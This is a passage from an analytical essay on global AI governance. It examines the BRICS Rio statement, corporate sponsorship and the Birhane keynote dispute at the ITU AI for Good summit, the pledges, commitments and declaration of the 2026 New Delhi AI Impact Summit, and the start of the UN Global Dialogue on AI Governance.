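The best evidence in the Rio text itself is the paragraph on disinformation. It covers fake images and recordings that could mislead voters, a problem in any country. But its list of dangers also includes "incitement of social unrest" and loss of trust in public institutions, and it asks for regulation and for tools to flag false content. It mentions privacy but not freedom of expression. A government that wanted to suppress an accurate video of police violence could call it a fake that threatened public order,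 and nothing in the paragraph would protect the person who posted it.

Rodrigues and colleagues compared the statement with one from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments that promotes rights on the internet. The Coalition put freedom of expression first, while BRICS wanted public institutions to do more to monitor and correct content. The Coalition also referred to the UN's principles on business and human rights, and to tools, such as risk assessments, that companies could use to respect them.

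The paragraph on data has a related weakness. The leaders want developing countries to have secure access to good data, subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security, among others, but they did not decide which of these should prevail in a conflict. If the government with the chatbot required the company to store citizens' questions inside the country, the questions might be harder for a foreign intelligence service to reach but easier for the local police. Belli and Jiang make the more general point that very similar policies can defend a nation from cyberattacks or put it under surveillance.

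Defenders of the statement can reasonably answer that Snowden's disclosures showed foreign surveillance was a real danger, and that a state that cannot control its infrastructure cannot protect anyone's data. Rich countries insist on similar freedom for themselves, as the national security exclusion in the Council of Europe's convention shows. The Rio statement also cannot release any government from the human rights treaties it has joined.

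The shield objection therefore applies better to what the leaders omitted than to anything they authorised. Belli (2026) proposes useful tests for a sovereignty policy, such as whether it widens a country's choices and reduces dependence on a single supplier. A censorship system built entirely by domestic companies could pass both. Protecting citizens would also require tests such as whether a court can stop the state from using their data, and the Rio leaders set no tests of this kind.

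They also reserved the "fundamental and leading role" in AI governance for governments, while promising to cooperate with companies, civil society and researchers. Rodrigues and colleagues see this as part of a wider disagreement. Many governments in the Global South want forums where states decide as equals, while civil society groups, companies and technical experts want a voice of their own. Even where the rules admit them, groups with little money struggle to attend because travel is expensive and visas can be hard to get. If they join by video, they miss the conversations in the corridors, which are often the most important diplomatic ones.

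## The AI for Good summit in Geneva: sponsors, speakers and a disputed keynote

The BRICS leaders wanted to govern AI through the UN, where every member state has a voice. Companies also take part in UN forums, and at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva they can buy some forms of participation. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards, launched the summit in 2017 and runs it with more than 50 UN partners and the Swiss government.

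The summit mainly showcases AI in areas such as health care, education and food security, especially in developing countries, and so combines the innovation and development framings. According to the ITU's *Geneva becomes world’s capital of AI in July* (2026), more than 11,000 people from 169 countries came in 2025 to the summit and a parallel UN event on the information society. The attendees included ministers from 100 countries, a valuable audience for any company that sells to governments.

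### What sponsors get for their money

The ITU's price list for the 2025 summit offered much more than a logo on the wall.

| Package | Price (Swiss francs) | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 250,000 | Showcase on the Centre Stage, talk on a smaller stage, welcome address at the speakers' reception, two seats at the AI governance lunch, one at a lunch with UN leaders, 25 m² of exhibition space |
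| Gold | 150,000 | Talk on a smaller stage, one seat at the AI governance lunch, 15 m² of exhibition space |
| Gala dinner | 130,000 | Welcome address and ten-minute presentation to up to 250 guests |
| Leaders Lounge | 100,000 | Thirty-minute presentation and a demonstration area among VIP guests |
| Private lunch | 60,000 | Welcome address to up to 65 guests, with invitations sent by the ITU |
| Workshop | 35,000 | Two-hour session that the sponsor designs and leads |
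| Equipped exhibition booth | 4,800 to 15,800 | Stand and one Gold Pass |

Diamond sponsors also got a meeting room, and the ITU would help arrange up to three private meetings with registered participants. The workshop package came with a promise to put the sponsor's favoured topics "up for debate and on the agenda". Sponsors could therefore pay to set part of the agenda, though on a small scale, because a workshop room had 50 seats and the 2025 summit had 280 sessions.

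The ITU's *AI for Good sponsorship brochure 2023* listed a Diamond package at 200,000 francs, and by 2025 the price had risen to 250,000. At that price, the six Diamond sponsors of 2025 would have paid 1.5 million francs in total. The 2023 brochure also listed a 25 percent discount for ITU members on the Gold package and anything above it, so with similar discounts the actual total may have been lower.

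Qwoted's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025*, an event listing for journalists, lists the six top-tier sponsors as Microsoft, Deloitte, China Mobile, the law firm DLA Piper, the Saudi cultural centre Ithra and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The ITU's announcement of the 2026 summit lists China Telecom and China Unicom in place of Ithra and DLA Piper, so state-owned Chinese telecoms operators made up half of the top tier. DLA Piper moved down to Gold. Amazon's cloud business, the Chinese manufacturer ZTE and ministries from Japan and South Korea were Gold sponsors in both years. Google, TikTok, IBM and Huawei had smaller roles in 2026.

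OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both prominent at Bletchley, are not on the 2026 sponsor list. The biggest sponsors mostly sell networks, cloud services and advice, which governments buy in large quantities.

A company can also join the ITU itself. The ITU, one of the specialised UN agencies that the BRICS leaders wanted involved in AI standards, has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and civil society organisations. In 2026 company members got 25 percent off all summit passes, according to the ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026).

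### Did almost half of the speakers come from technology companies?

Alanoca and Okolo (2026) accused the Geneva summit of "corporate capture" in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They wrote that almost half of the summit's 2025 speakers came from technology companies, but did not explain how they arrived at that figure.

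The figure closely matches a count by Abeba Birhane of the AI Accountability Lab, the critic of public interest AI at the Paris summit. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]* sorted the 82 Centre Stage speakers by their affiliations on the event website. She found 37 from industry (45 percent), five from academia and three from civil society. The other 37 belonged to none of these groups. The stage's programme also included UN officials, ministers and musicians.

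If this is the source, Brookings read it too broadly in two ways. The count covers only one stage, which had about a tenth of the more than 800 speakers reported in the ITU's *AI for Good Member States briefing 2026* (2026). "Industry" also includes more than technology companies, since the Centre Stage had executives from Deloitte and Universal Music. Some speakers are hard to classify. Birhane runs a university laboratory, but the ITU's *Featured speakers and demos at the AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) introduced her as a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit.

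The narrower finding is still informative because the summit put its keynotes and best-known speakers on the Centre Stage. According to the ITU, 28 percent of attendees in 2024 came from industry and start-ups, 14 percent from academia and 9 percent from non-profits. The speaker and attendance figures cover different years and may use different definitions, but business seems to have had a much larger share of the main stage than of the audience.

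Some of this prominence came with sponsorship. The ITU's 2025 programme lists people from Microsoft, Deloitte and DLA Piper at the speakers' welcome reception. All three were Diamond sponsors, whose package included a welcome address there. The role of sponsorship is less clear in other cases. China Telecom, a Gold sponsor, had twenty minutes in the main programme, and Digital Watch's *Embracing AI for Good* (2025) summarises a talk about how the company had become a technology business. The talk included in the Gold package was on a smaller stage, so the ITU may have invited China Telecom for other reasons. DLA Piper had a session on how countries without older rules could regulate AI, a subject on which law firms sell advice. The ITU's online programme does not mark which sessions came with a package, so the audience could not tell paid slots from invited ones.

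### Birhane's keynote

The ITU had advertised Birhane as a featured speaker three weeks before the 2025 summit. Her talk was titled "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the belief that technology can solve social problems. She had submitted an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. The published abstract mentioned "tech monopolies", so her general argument cannot have surprised the organisers.

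On 8 July she arrived shortly after eight in the morning to rehearse for a talk at 10:45. Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Birhane's own post give the following sequence:

1. About two hours before the talk, the organisers told her that she could not present the slides as they were. She could have an informal conversation on stage without slides, or change them.
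2. Over the next hour they went through the slides together. Birhane removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also took out a slide that linked Meta to the illegal downloading of data.
3. The organisers objected to one more slide, which read "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. They wanted her to delete it or add hundreds of other logos, so that it would not single out those five.
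4. Birhane refused, and they told her to withdraw.
5. Another speaker, who happened to be there, suggested that she talk to The New York Times. About ten minutes after telling her to withdraw, the organisers let her go ahead with the slide.

The altered deck, Birhane's *AI for social good* (2025), still contained a sentence describing "Big tech and AI companies that enable war crimes" as unreliable guardians of the social good. Most of the talk was about other matters. Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) summarises her argument that algorithms consistently harm marginalised people, with welfare allocation systems as the main example. Birhane later noticed that the official recording was missing the first five or six minutes, and the organisers had not told her why. She gave the full version at MozFest, Mozilla's festival, as she discussed on the podcast Computer Says Maybe.

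The ITU told Coda Story, a news site that published a condensed version of Birhane's post, that all speakers were "welcome to share their personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society. According to Coda, the ITU did not deny demanding the cuts. Birhane said that nobody from the ITU had contacted her or apologised.

Most of the details come from Birhane, but she published both versions of the slides and the ITU had a chance to contradict her, so it is reasonable to accept that the organisers asked for the changes. Their motive is much less certain. At least three of the five companies on the disputed slide were supporting the summit: Microsoft as a Diamond sponsor, Amazon's cloud business as a Gold sponsor and Cisco as a networking and session partner. The request for hundreds of extra logos was plainly meant to protect particular companies from blame. Birhane concluded that the ITU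 puts business before people.

However, neither account contains evidence that a sponsor complained or even knew about the slides. The first cuts concerned a war and the conduct of a state, and a UN agency whose members include Israel and the United States might have wanted them even without corporate sponsors. Organisers may also fear a legal claim when a speaker accuses named firms of enabling crimes. But under the rule of anticipated reactions, an organiser who depends on sponsors may protect them without being asked, so their money could have influenced the cuts without leaving any record of a request.

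Whatever the organisers' motive, it was bad practice to raise the objection on the morning of the talk. They had the slides for a week, and the delay left Birhane little time to seek advice or appeal.

### The case for company money

The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, defends company involvement as a practical need. "No organization can single-handedly put AI at the service of all humanity", she said in ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* (2026), and stressed the combined expertise of partners from different sectors. Companies own most of the networks, data centres and models that a health ministry would need. The government with the benefits chatbot could use the summit to compare several suppliers in one week and meet officials from countries that had already bought from them.

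Sponsors may also help people who could never buy a package. In 2025 a general pass was free and gave access to every stage. The summit also held the final of a youth robotics competition, with teams from countries such as Ethiopia, Nepal and Zambia. But the free pass did not cover flights or hotel rooms in Geneva. According to the ITU's own figures, 21 percent of participants came from developing countries in 2025, down from 25 percent in 2024.

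Critics spoke at the summit despite its company funding. Birhane's session came just before one with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, on the downsides of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The summit also had a day on AI governance, with officials from China, France, Singapore and the United States. On one panel, representatives of Amazon's cloud business, the European Commission and Signal discussed rules for advanced AI.

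Sponsorship bought time on stage and meals with officials, but any effect on policy is harder to trace. Deloitte, a Diamond sponsor in both years, was the ITU's partner on a report that gives policymakers a framework for adopting AI and designing policy. A consultancy benefits when governments follow guidance it helped to write, but Deloitte may have been chosen for its expertise. At the 2026 summit the ITU announced a group to work on digital identity for AI agents and on keeping their behaviour accountable. Several sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject, but a standards agency has good reasons of its own to take it up. A sponsor's proposal that appeared in an ITU standard over the objections of other members would be stronger evidence of influence.

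### July 2026: a new fee and a commission with company chiefs

The next summit ran from 7 to 10 July 2026, in the same week and building as the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) put attendance for the week at more than 12,000.

The ITU introduced an entrance fee, which it said would support "an enhanced event experience". The cheapest ordinary pass cost 50 francs, according to Geneva Tourism's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, and gave less access than the earlier free pass. It covered the exhibition and demonstrations, but the Centre Stage was reserved for premium passes, which started at 890 francs, according to the venue's announcement, Palexpo's *AI for Good Global Summit*. Government delegations, UN staff and civil society delegations still entered free, and NGOs accredited at the UN in Geneva could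 get two Gold Passes each. The change therefore mostly affected members of the public who wanted to hear the main speakers in person.

The ITU's June announcement included no new rule on what speakers may show or how early organisers must raise an objection. It listed 48 featured speakers, 16 of them under technology and industry, including one university president. It listed two more, from Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, as researchers. The list is a selection from more than 1,000 speakers, so it cannot show whether industry's share of the programme changed after 2025. The sponsors Microsoft, Amazon, Deloitte and the Technology Innovation Institute each had someone on it. The list also included several critics and rights advocates, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tristan Harris and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. Birhane was not on it, and had told Goudarzi a year earlier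 that another invitation was very unlikely.

The AI for Good Global Commission met for the first time at the summit. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) describes it as an attempt to connect executives who build advanced AI with political leaders. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff co-chair it, with Bogdan-Martin as vice-chair. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) says the commission has more than 40 founding members, described as leaders from government, business and international organisations. It does not mention civil society. Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission* (2026) lists the heads of Accenture, Qualcomm, Vodafone, Cohere and Reliance Industries among the members.

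The commission can only advise, but its remit is much broader than promoting products. The ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* covers the concentration of computing power and data, the limits of large language models and the effects of heavy AI use on young people's judgement and learning. Some of these subjects are uncomfortable for the companies represented on the commission. At the first meeting, members called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI.

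Salesforce is not on the ITU's list of sponsors for 2026, so Benioff's role as co-chair was apparently not part of a sponsorship package. The role lets him help decide which questions heads of state and company chiefs discuss together, which no package on the 2025 price list offered, even at 250,000 francs.

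## New Delhi, February 2026: access, investment and a company showcase

In the week of 16 February 2026, India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley, and the first in the Global South. It put company chiefs on stage with its prime minister five months before the AI for Good commission first met in Geneva. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, put attendance at more than 500,000, and Singh and colleagues put it at about 600,000. Neither figure is comparable with attendance in Paris, because the Indian organisers opened the exhibition to the general public and most visitors had nothing to do with the diplomacy.

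Companies had gained access in Paris mainly by offering investment, and in Geneva partly by paying for stands and speaking slots. In Delhi they could exhibit their products and pledge money in the same week.

### People, Planet and Progress

India gave the summit one "mantra", impact, and three "sutras", or themes: People, Planet and Progress. Seven working groups, which the organisers called "chakras", covered human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, democratising AI resources, and social good. Under People, delegates discussed AI skills, changes in work and neglected languages. Planet covered AI's energy use. Progress covered access to the computing power, datasets and open models that a country needs to build AI rather than only buy it.

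The Paris summit had already addressed work, the environment and digital divides. India shifted the emphasis further towards adoption, meaning the use of existing AI in farming, health care, schools and government offices. Only one of the New Delhi summit's seven working groups dealt with how to control the most advanced models, which had been the main subject at Bletchley.

The group on social good produced the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that have worked somewhere. Each entry records results, partners and what another country would need to copy the project. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms that users in Africa are piloting. The tool needs modest resources, and a shared common law history makes it easier to transfer. Before signing a contract, the government with the benefits chatbot could use the collection to find out what a similar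 service had required elsewhere.

But it would find only successes there. Singh and colleagues recommend adding projects that failed or harmed users, and warn that the collection will become unreliable without a permanent institution and stable funding. Carnegie India, the think tank where they work, contributed to the Commons, so their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise.

### What companies gained in Delhi

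More than 300 exhibitors filled ten themed pavilions. Perrigo (2026), reporting from Delhi for TIME in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, thought the summit was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for Indian AI as a venue for diplomacy. The Bengaluru company Sarvam AI presented two new language models that support 22 Indian languages. The organisers evicted an Indian university that had passed off a Chinese-made robot dog as a domestic invention.

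India was already a very large market for the American companies. According to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a "Global AI Commons"*, 100 million people there used ChatGPT every week, more than in any country except the United States. India was also the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave keynotes on 19 February. Perrigo describes them as "in dealmaking mode". They praised India's digital public services and its programmers, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that advanced AI might bring the country 25 percent annual growth, which he admitted might "sound absurd". But they also raised dangers that the summit's themes hardly covered. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away and warned of a global totalitarian regime. More than half the hall was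 empty because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security reasons.

That same day Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired a private roundtable of chief executives, and several American company heads also met him or other Indian leaders separately. The Asia Group reports that they discussed investment, joint research and supply chains. These topics suggest what the companies wanted to discuss, but not what they obtained. Their deals with Indian companies are easier to document. OpenAI became the first customer of a new data centre business owned by the Tata group, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and an option to grow tenfold. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and partnered with Infosys, an Indian IT services company.

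Better evidence that business had privileged access to policymaking predates the summit. In August 2025 India's IT ministry circulated a draft national policy on data centres and consulted industry representatives about it. The ministry had still not published the draft by the end of April 2026. Singh and colleagues had to rely on industry representatives' public statements to describe its probable contents, which include tax incentives and simpler approvals. A farmer worried about groundwater near a planned site could not have commented on a text that the ministry had shown only to industry.

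### Why the investment totals differ

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the investment "boost" from the summit at $200 billion. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to NewsX (2026). The largest individual pledges partly explain the gap.

| Investor | Sum | Period and status |
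|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries, Indian conglomerate | $110 billion | Over seven years |
| Adani Group, Indian conglomerate | $100 billion | By 2035 |
| Microsoft | $50 billion | By 2030, an earlier commitment for the whole Global South |
| Google | $15 billion | AI hub in Visakhapatnam, restated at the summit |
| Yotta Data Services with Nvidia | $2–3 billion | Around 21,000 advanced chips |
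| Consortium led by Blackstone, an investment firm | $600 million | Controlling stake in Neysa, an Indian AI cloud company |

Reliance and Adani together promised $210 billion, which alone accounts for the lower total. Adding Google brings the sum to $225 billion, and adding Microsoft brings it to $275 billion, though a strict count of new money for India would exclude both. Adani also projected a $150 billion "pipeline" in server manufacturing, cloud services and electrical equipment, which a broader count might include. The published totals do not show which of these items the minister counted.

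The pledges look less extraordinary as annual sums. Reliance's comes to just under $16 billion a year and Adani's to about $11 billion. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone. Everything promised in Delhi, much of it for the 2030s, adds up to about a third of that.

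The biggest investors in Delhi were Indian conglomerates, whereas those in Paris had been foreign. This suited the Indian government, which wanted domestically owned computing power, although Adani already had data centre partnerships with Google and Microsoft. India generates nearly 20 percent of the world's data but has about 3 percent of its data centre capacity. Just before the summit, the government's budget introduced a long tax holiday for cloud companies that use Indian infrastructure. The investors were therefore partly responding to existing policy, much as those in Paris had been.

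Data centres may leave residents with less water. Singh and colleagues include an estimate that Indian data centres will consume 358 billion litres of water in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Most existing data centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, which are already short of water. A developer can build a data centre without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and the national guidelines on energy efficiency are only advisory. One of the summit's working groups issued principles on energy-efficient AI, but these are also voluntary.

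### The company commitments, clause by clause

Also on 19 February, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he called twelve company leaders onto the stage by their first names, beginning with "Sundar, Sam, Dario", and Modi then joined them. The Asia Group names eleven of the companies and organisations that made the commitments, of which seven are foreign (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). Singh and colleagues count thirteen in total.

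In the first commitment, on "real-world AI usage", the companies promised to analyse how people use their systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form before the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Governments are meant to use the results to learn how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. The data could help labour ministries, which have few other ways to find out which tasks people now give to chatbots. But each company will be reporting on itself, and usage data leave out the workers who matter most to a labour ministry. If a call centre replaces half its staff with an AI system, the developer's figures will include the call centre's heavy use of the system but not the job losses.

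The second commitment concerns "multilingual and contextual evaluations", meaning tests of how well a model works in different languages and cultures. The companies will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages. They keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), a report by an Indian news agency, so a company can choose the tests by which others will judge it. (Digital Watch's summary lists four areas instead of two, because Vaishnaw read out the second commitment in three versions.)

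This clause addresses a real weakness. If the company behind the benefits chatbot honoured it, the government might learn before launch that the system gives poor answers in the country's main languages. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the promise "a massive step forward" and credit years of work by researchers and civil society for it. One of the four authors heads a research centre at the National Law University Delhi.

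They also explain how a company could keep the promise without learning much. The cheapest method is to translate an English test. But a translated health test may barely cover tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in the West, so a model could score well and still fail Indian patients. Some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. A better example is Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers, who know what words patients use and how long patients want answers to be.

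Bhatia and colleagues therefore ask for evaluators independent of the companies, publication of the detailed results, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. The Delhi commitments contain none of these. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7.

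All seven foreign companies had signed the Seoul commitments on severe risks. In Delhi they added nothing about dangerous capabilities or when a developer should stop, and Perrigo found no overt mention of earlier attempts to coordinate on such risks. Their Delhi promises largely match their commercial interests, since usage figures advertise a product and better Hindi helps to sell it. The companies are therefore more likely to keep these promises, but they might have done much of this work anyway.

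### A declaration that almost everyone could endorse

*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) reproduces the full text of the declaration, which has a section for each working group and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In nearly every section, the governments recognise that something is important and then "take note" of a voluntary initiative. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without approving it.

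| Working group | Heading in the declaration | Main initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Social good | Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons |
| Safe and trusted AI | Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools |
| Science | Science | International network of research institutions |
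| Inclusion | Access for Social Empowerment | Platform for sharing lessons |
| Human capital | Human Capital | Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience | Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook |

On access, the governments agree that AI resources should be more affordable and that all countries need them "to develop, adopt and deploy AI", but none promises to supply them. Even the Charter, which sets out only a voluntary framework for sharing such resources, had 25 endorsers, far fewer than the declaration that takes note of it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion global AI fund at the summit's opening, but the declaration does not mention a fund.

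On trust, the governments favour "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation" while serving the public interest. They mention sovereignty only once, promising to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". The BRICS leaders had made a much fuller claim to sovereignty in Rio.

The Delhi declaration does not contain the word "rights" or mention privacy, bias, discrimination or the United Nations. The Bletchley Declaration had covered human rights, bias and privacy. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the main text of the Bletchley summit, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in Delhi's.

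The headings give a clue to the reason. The declaration changed "inclusion" and "safe and trusted AI", the names of two of India's working groups, to "access" and "secure and trusted AI". The second group had also proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which seems to be the repository that the declaration calls the Trusted AI Commons. The new wording avoids the language of inclusivity and safety that the Trump administration had resisted in Paris. The declaration also treats AI's environmental burden mainly as a matter of energy efficiency.

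On 20 February, Vaishnaw told reporters that there was already "huge consensus" and that India was just trying to "maximize the number" of endorsers, according to the American news site Common Dreams. The site still expected the United States to stay out, but the United States endorsed the text. Readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether Washington asked for the changes or Indian negotiators made them in advance, as the rule of anticipated reactions would predict.

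By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had joined the New Delhi Declaration. Three days later IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91. A later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs adds Colombia, for a total of 92. That total includes the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so some accounts are wrong to report 92 countries.

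The list is less representative of the Global South than the summit's theme might suggest. It includes all 27 EU member states but only twelve of Africa's 54 countries. Nigeria, which signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, is missing, as is South Africa, the only BRICS country not on the list. Governments may be missing for reasons such as slow paperwork, so their absence does not prove that they objected.

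### "We totally reject global governance of AI"

While Vaishnaw was still collecting signatures, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told delegates that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that governments should write AI rules locally because the rules should serve the needs of particular people. He said international forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and that a focus on speculative risks protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

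He still called policies that safeguard the public interest necessary for trust, and said the administration supported a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. The American endorsement, which Brookings thought noteworthy after the refusal in Paris, is therefore less contradictory than it first appears. The Delhi text also creates no international authority, leaves out the UN and respects national sovereignty, so the United States could sign it without giving up anything.

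The rest of the speech was largely a sales pitch for American suppliers, of whom Kratsios said, "They build it; it's yours." He redefined "sovereignty", a word that had been used mostly by critics of American technology. "Real AI sovereignty", he argued, means owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's own people. He called self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country because AI depends on too many parts, from chips and electricity to cloud services and models, which the industry calls the AI stack. He said countries should therefore buy the best components now, while their own companies develop theirs.

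He then announced several measures under the American AI Exports Program, which White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes in more detail:

- The National Champions Initiative will build a partner country's leading AI companies into the packages that the United States exports.
- A new World Bank fund, together with programmes at American agencies such as the Export-Import Bank, will help countries pay.
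- The Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, will send volunteers with technical skills to help run AI in public services.
- An AI Agent Standards Initiative will support common standards, led by industry, for AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

This is industrial policy described as development, but it would also meet some real needs. If the government with the benefits chatbot chose an American package, it might get a loan for the servers, a contract for a local software company and a volunteer to help its civil servants. The United States was at least offering credit, which the BRICS leaders had not done in Rio.

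The offer is weakest on control. A ministry may own the building and the servers but still need American replacement chips and updates to a model it cannot repair. The supplier's government can also change its policy. Kratsios mentioned the export tiers that Trump's administration had withdrawn, and a later president could restore them. Belli asks whether a policy reduces dependence on a single supplier, which is a stricter test of sovereignty than who owns the equipment.

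### India joins Pax Silica

On the day of that speech, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of nine countries that cooperate on critical minerals, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains. In an accompanying document, the U.S.-India AI Opportunity Partnership, the two governments promised regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction, and more cross-border investment and data centres, with private companies taking the lead.

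China endorsed the summit's declaration while India, the host, was joining a group meant to limit China's role in AI. Few Chinese representatives attended, because the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. The Asia Group reads India's decision to join as hedging, since India has separate mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia. India also belongs to BRICS and would host its summit in New Delhi later in the year.

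Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* (2026) summarises digital policy researcher Marília Maciel's concern that Pax Silica may bring India investment and technology but ties AI more closely to rival blocs. Maciel also noted that sovereignty received little emphasis in Delhi, although many people see India as its champion, and concluded that governments use the idea to suit their immediate interests.

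For most other governments, the bilateral documents may matter more than the declaration. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Perrigo that so few countries build frontier systems that nothing forces those few into a global conversation. A country with no leading developer, few chips and little money has almost nothing to trade for influence over the rules. India, by contrast, could offer the United States an enormous market and a large technical workforce.

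### The Indian government's case and its critics

Vaishnaw based his case for the summit's agenda on the claim that a technology is valuable only if its benefits reach the masses. Supporters add that the usual debate about the largest models is not the most relevant one for countries with overstretched hospitals, uneven schooling and farms exposed to climate shocks. A clinic without a doctor may need a tested diagnostic tool more urgently than an international agreement on superintelligence. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, liked the summit's official motto, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have used it. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute welcomed India's refusal to treat AI as a race between the United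 States and China.

This is a strong argument for discussing access, but it does not explain why the declaration had to leave out rights. The patient at that clinic also needs someone to complain to if the tool is wrong, and the government could have covered both access and rights in one text, as it did at Bletchley. The endorsed text is narrower than the case Vaishnaw, the minister, made for it in his speech, where he spoke of finding collective solutions to AI's risks and of placing "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI".

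Critics from India and elsewhere in the Global South objected to the summit without asking for less access to AI. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, said that "correct words" in Delhi fed "an insidious narrative of inevitability", and that she was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs, electricity and the effects on artists. India's huge IT workforce may be especially exposed to the coding tools the visiting executives were promoting. Posters across the city promoted "all inclusive" AI, but Perrigo cites reports that the authorities had evicted homeless people from the road to the venue.

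Maciel, who is Brazilian, criticised the diplomacy instead. She argued that India had moved many of its priorities into working groups and voluntary initiatives, and that the new charters and platforms added to a crowded field. Brazil's government endorsed the declaration.

Governments and civil society differ in the same way over the language commitment. A ministry that wants AI in local languages can cooperate with the developers and regard better test scores as progress. The Delhi researchers and their co-authors want speakers of those languages to help design the tests, and outsiders to run them. They had their own meeting on multilingual testing at the summit, but it gave them no power to make the companies accept independent evaluators. The Delhi commitments also fell short of the binding rules and equal seat for affected communities that Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute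 had asked for in 2023.

Safety is a concern in developing countries too. Although India, the host, had taken the subject out of the declaration, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI during the summit. The network will carry out safety research and train researchers for the developing world.

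## The UN Global Dialogue, July 2026: access for all, division over rights

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than five months after Michael Kratsios, in Delhi, named it as a forum that spreads fear of AI. All 193 UN member states could attend. The General Assembly had written a purpose into the resolution that created the forum, so no host government chose the theme.

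### How the UN got its own AI forum

The UN became a rival to the AI summits in several steps, beginning with two General Assembly resolutions in 2024. The American resolution concerned "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the Chinese one concerned capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries gain the skills, institutions and equipment to use and govern AI. The two themes still have separate groups of supporters. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promote rights on the internet, welcomed the American text as progress in its *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. China works on capacity-building through a UN "Group of Friends", an informal group of states with a shared interest.

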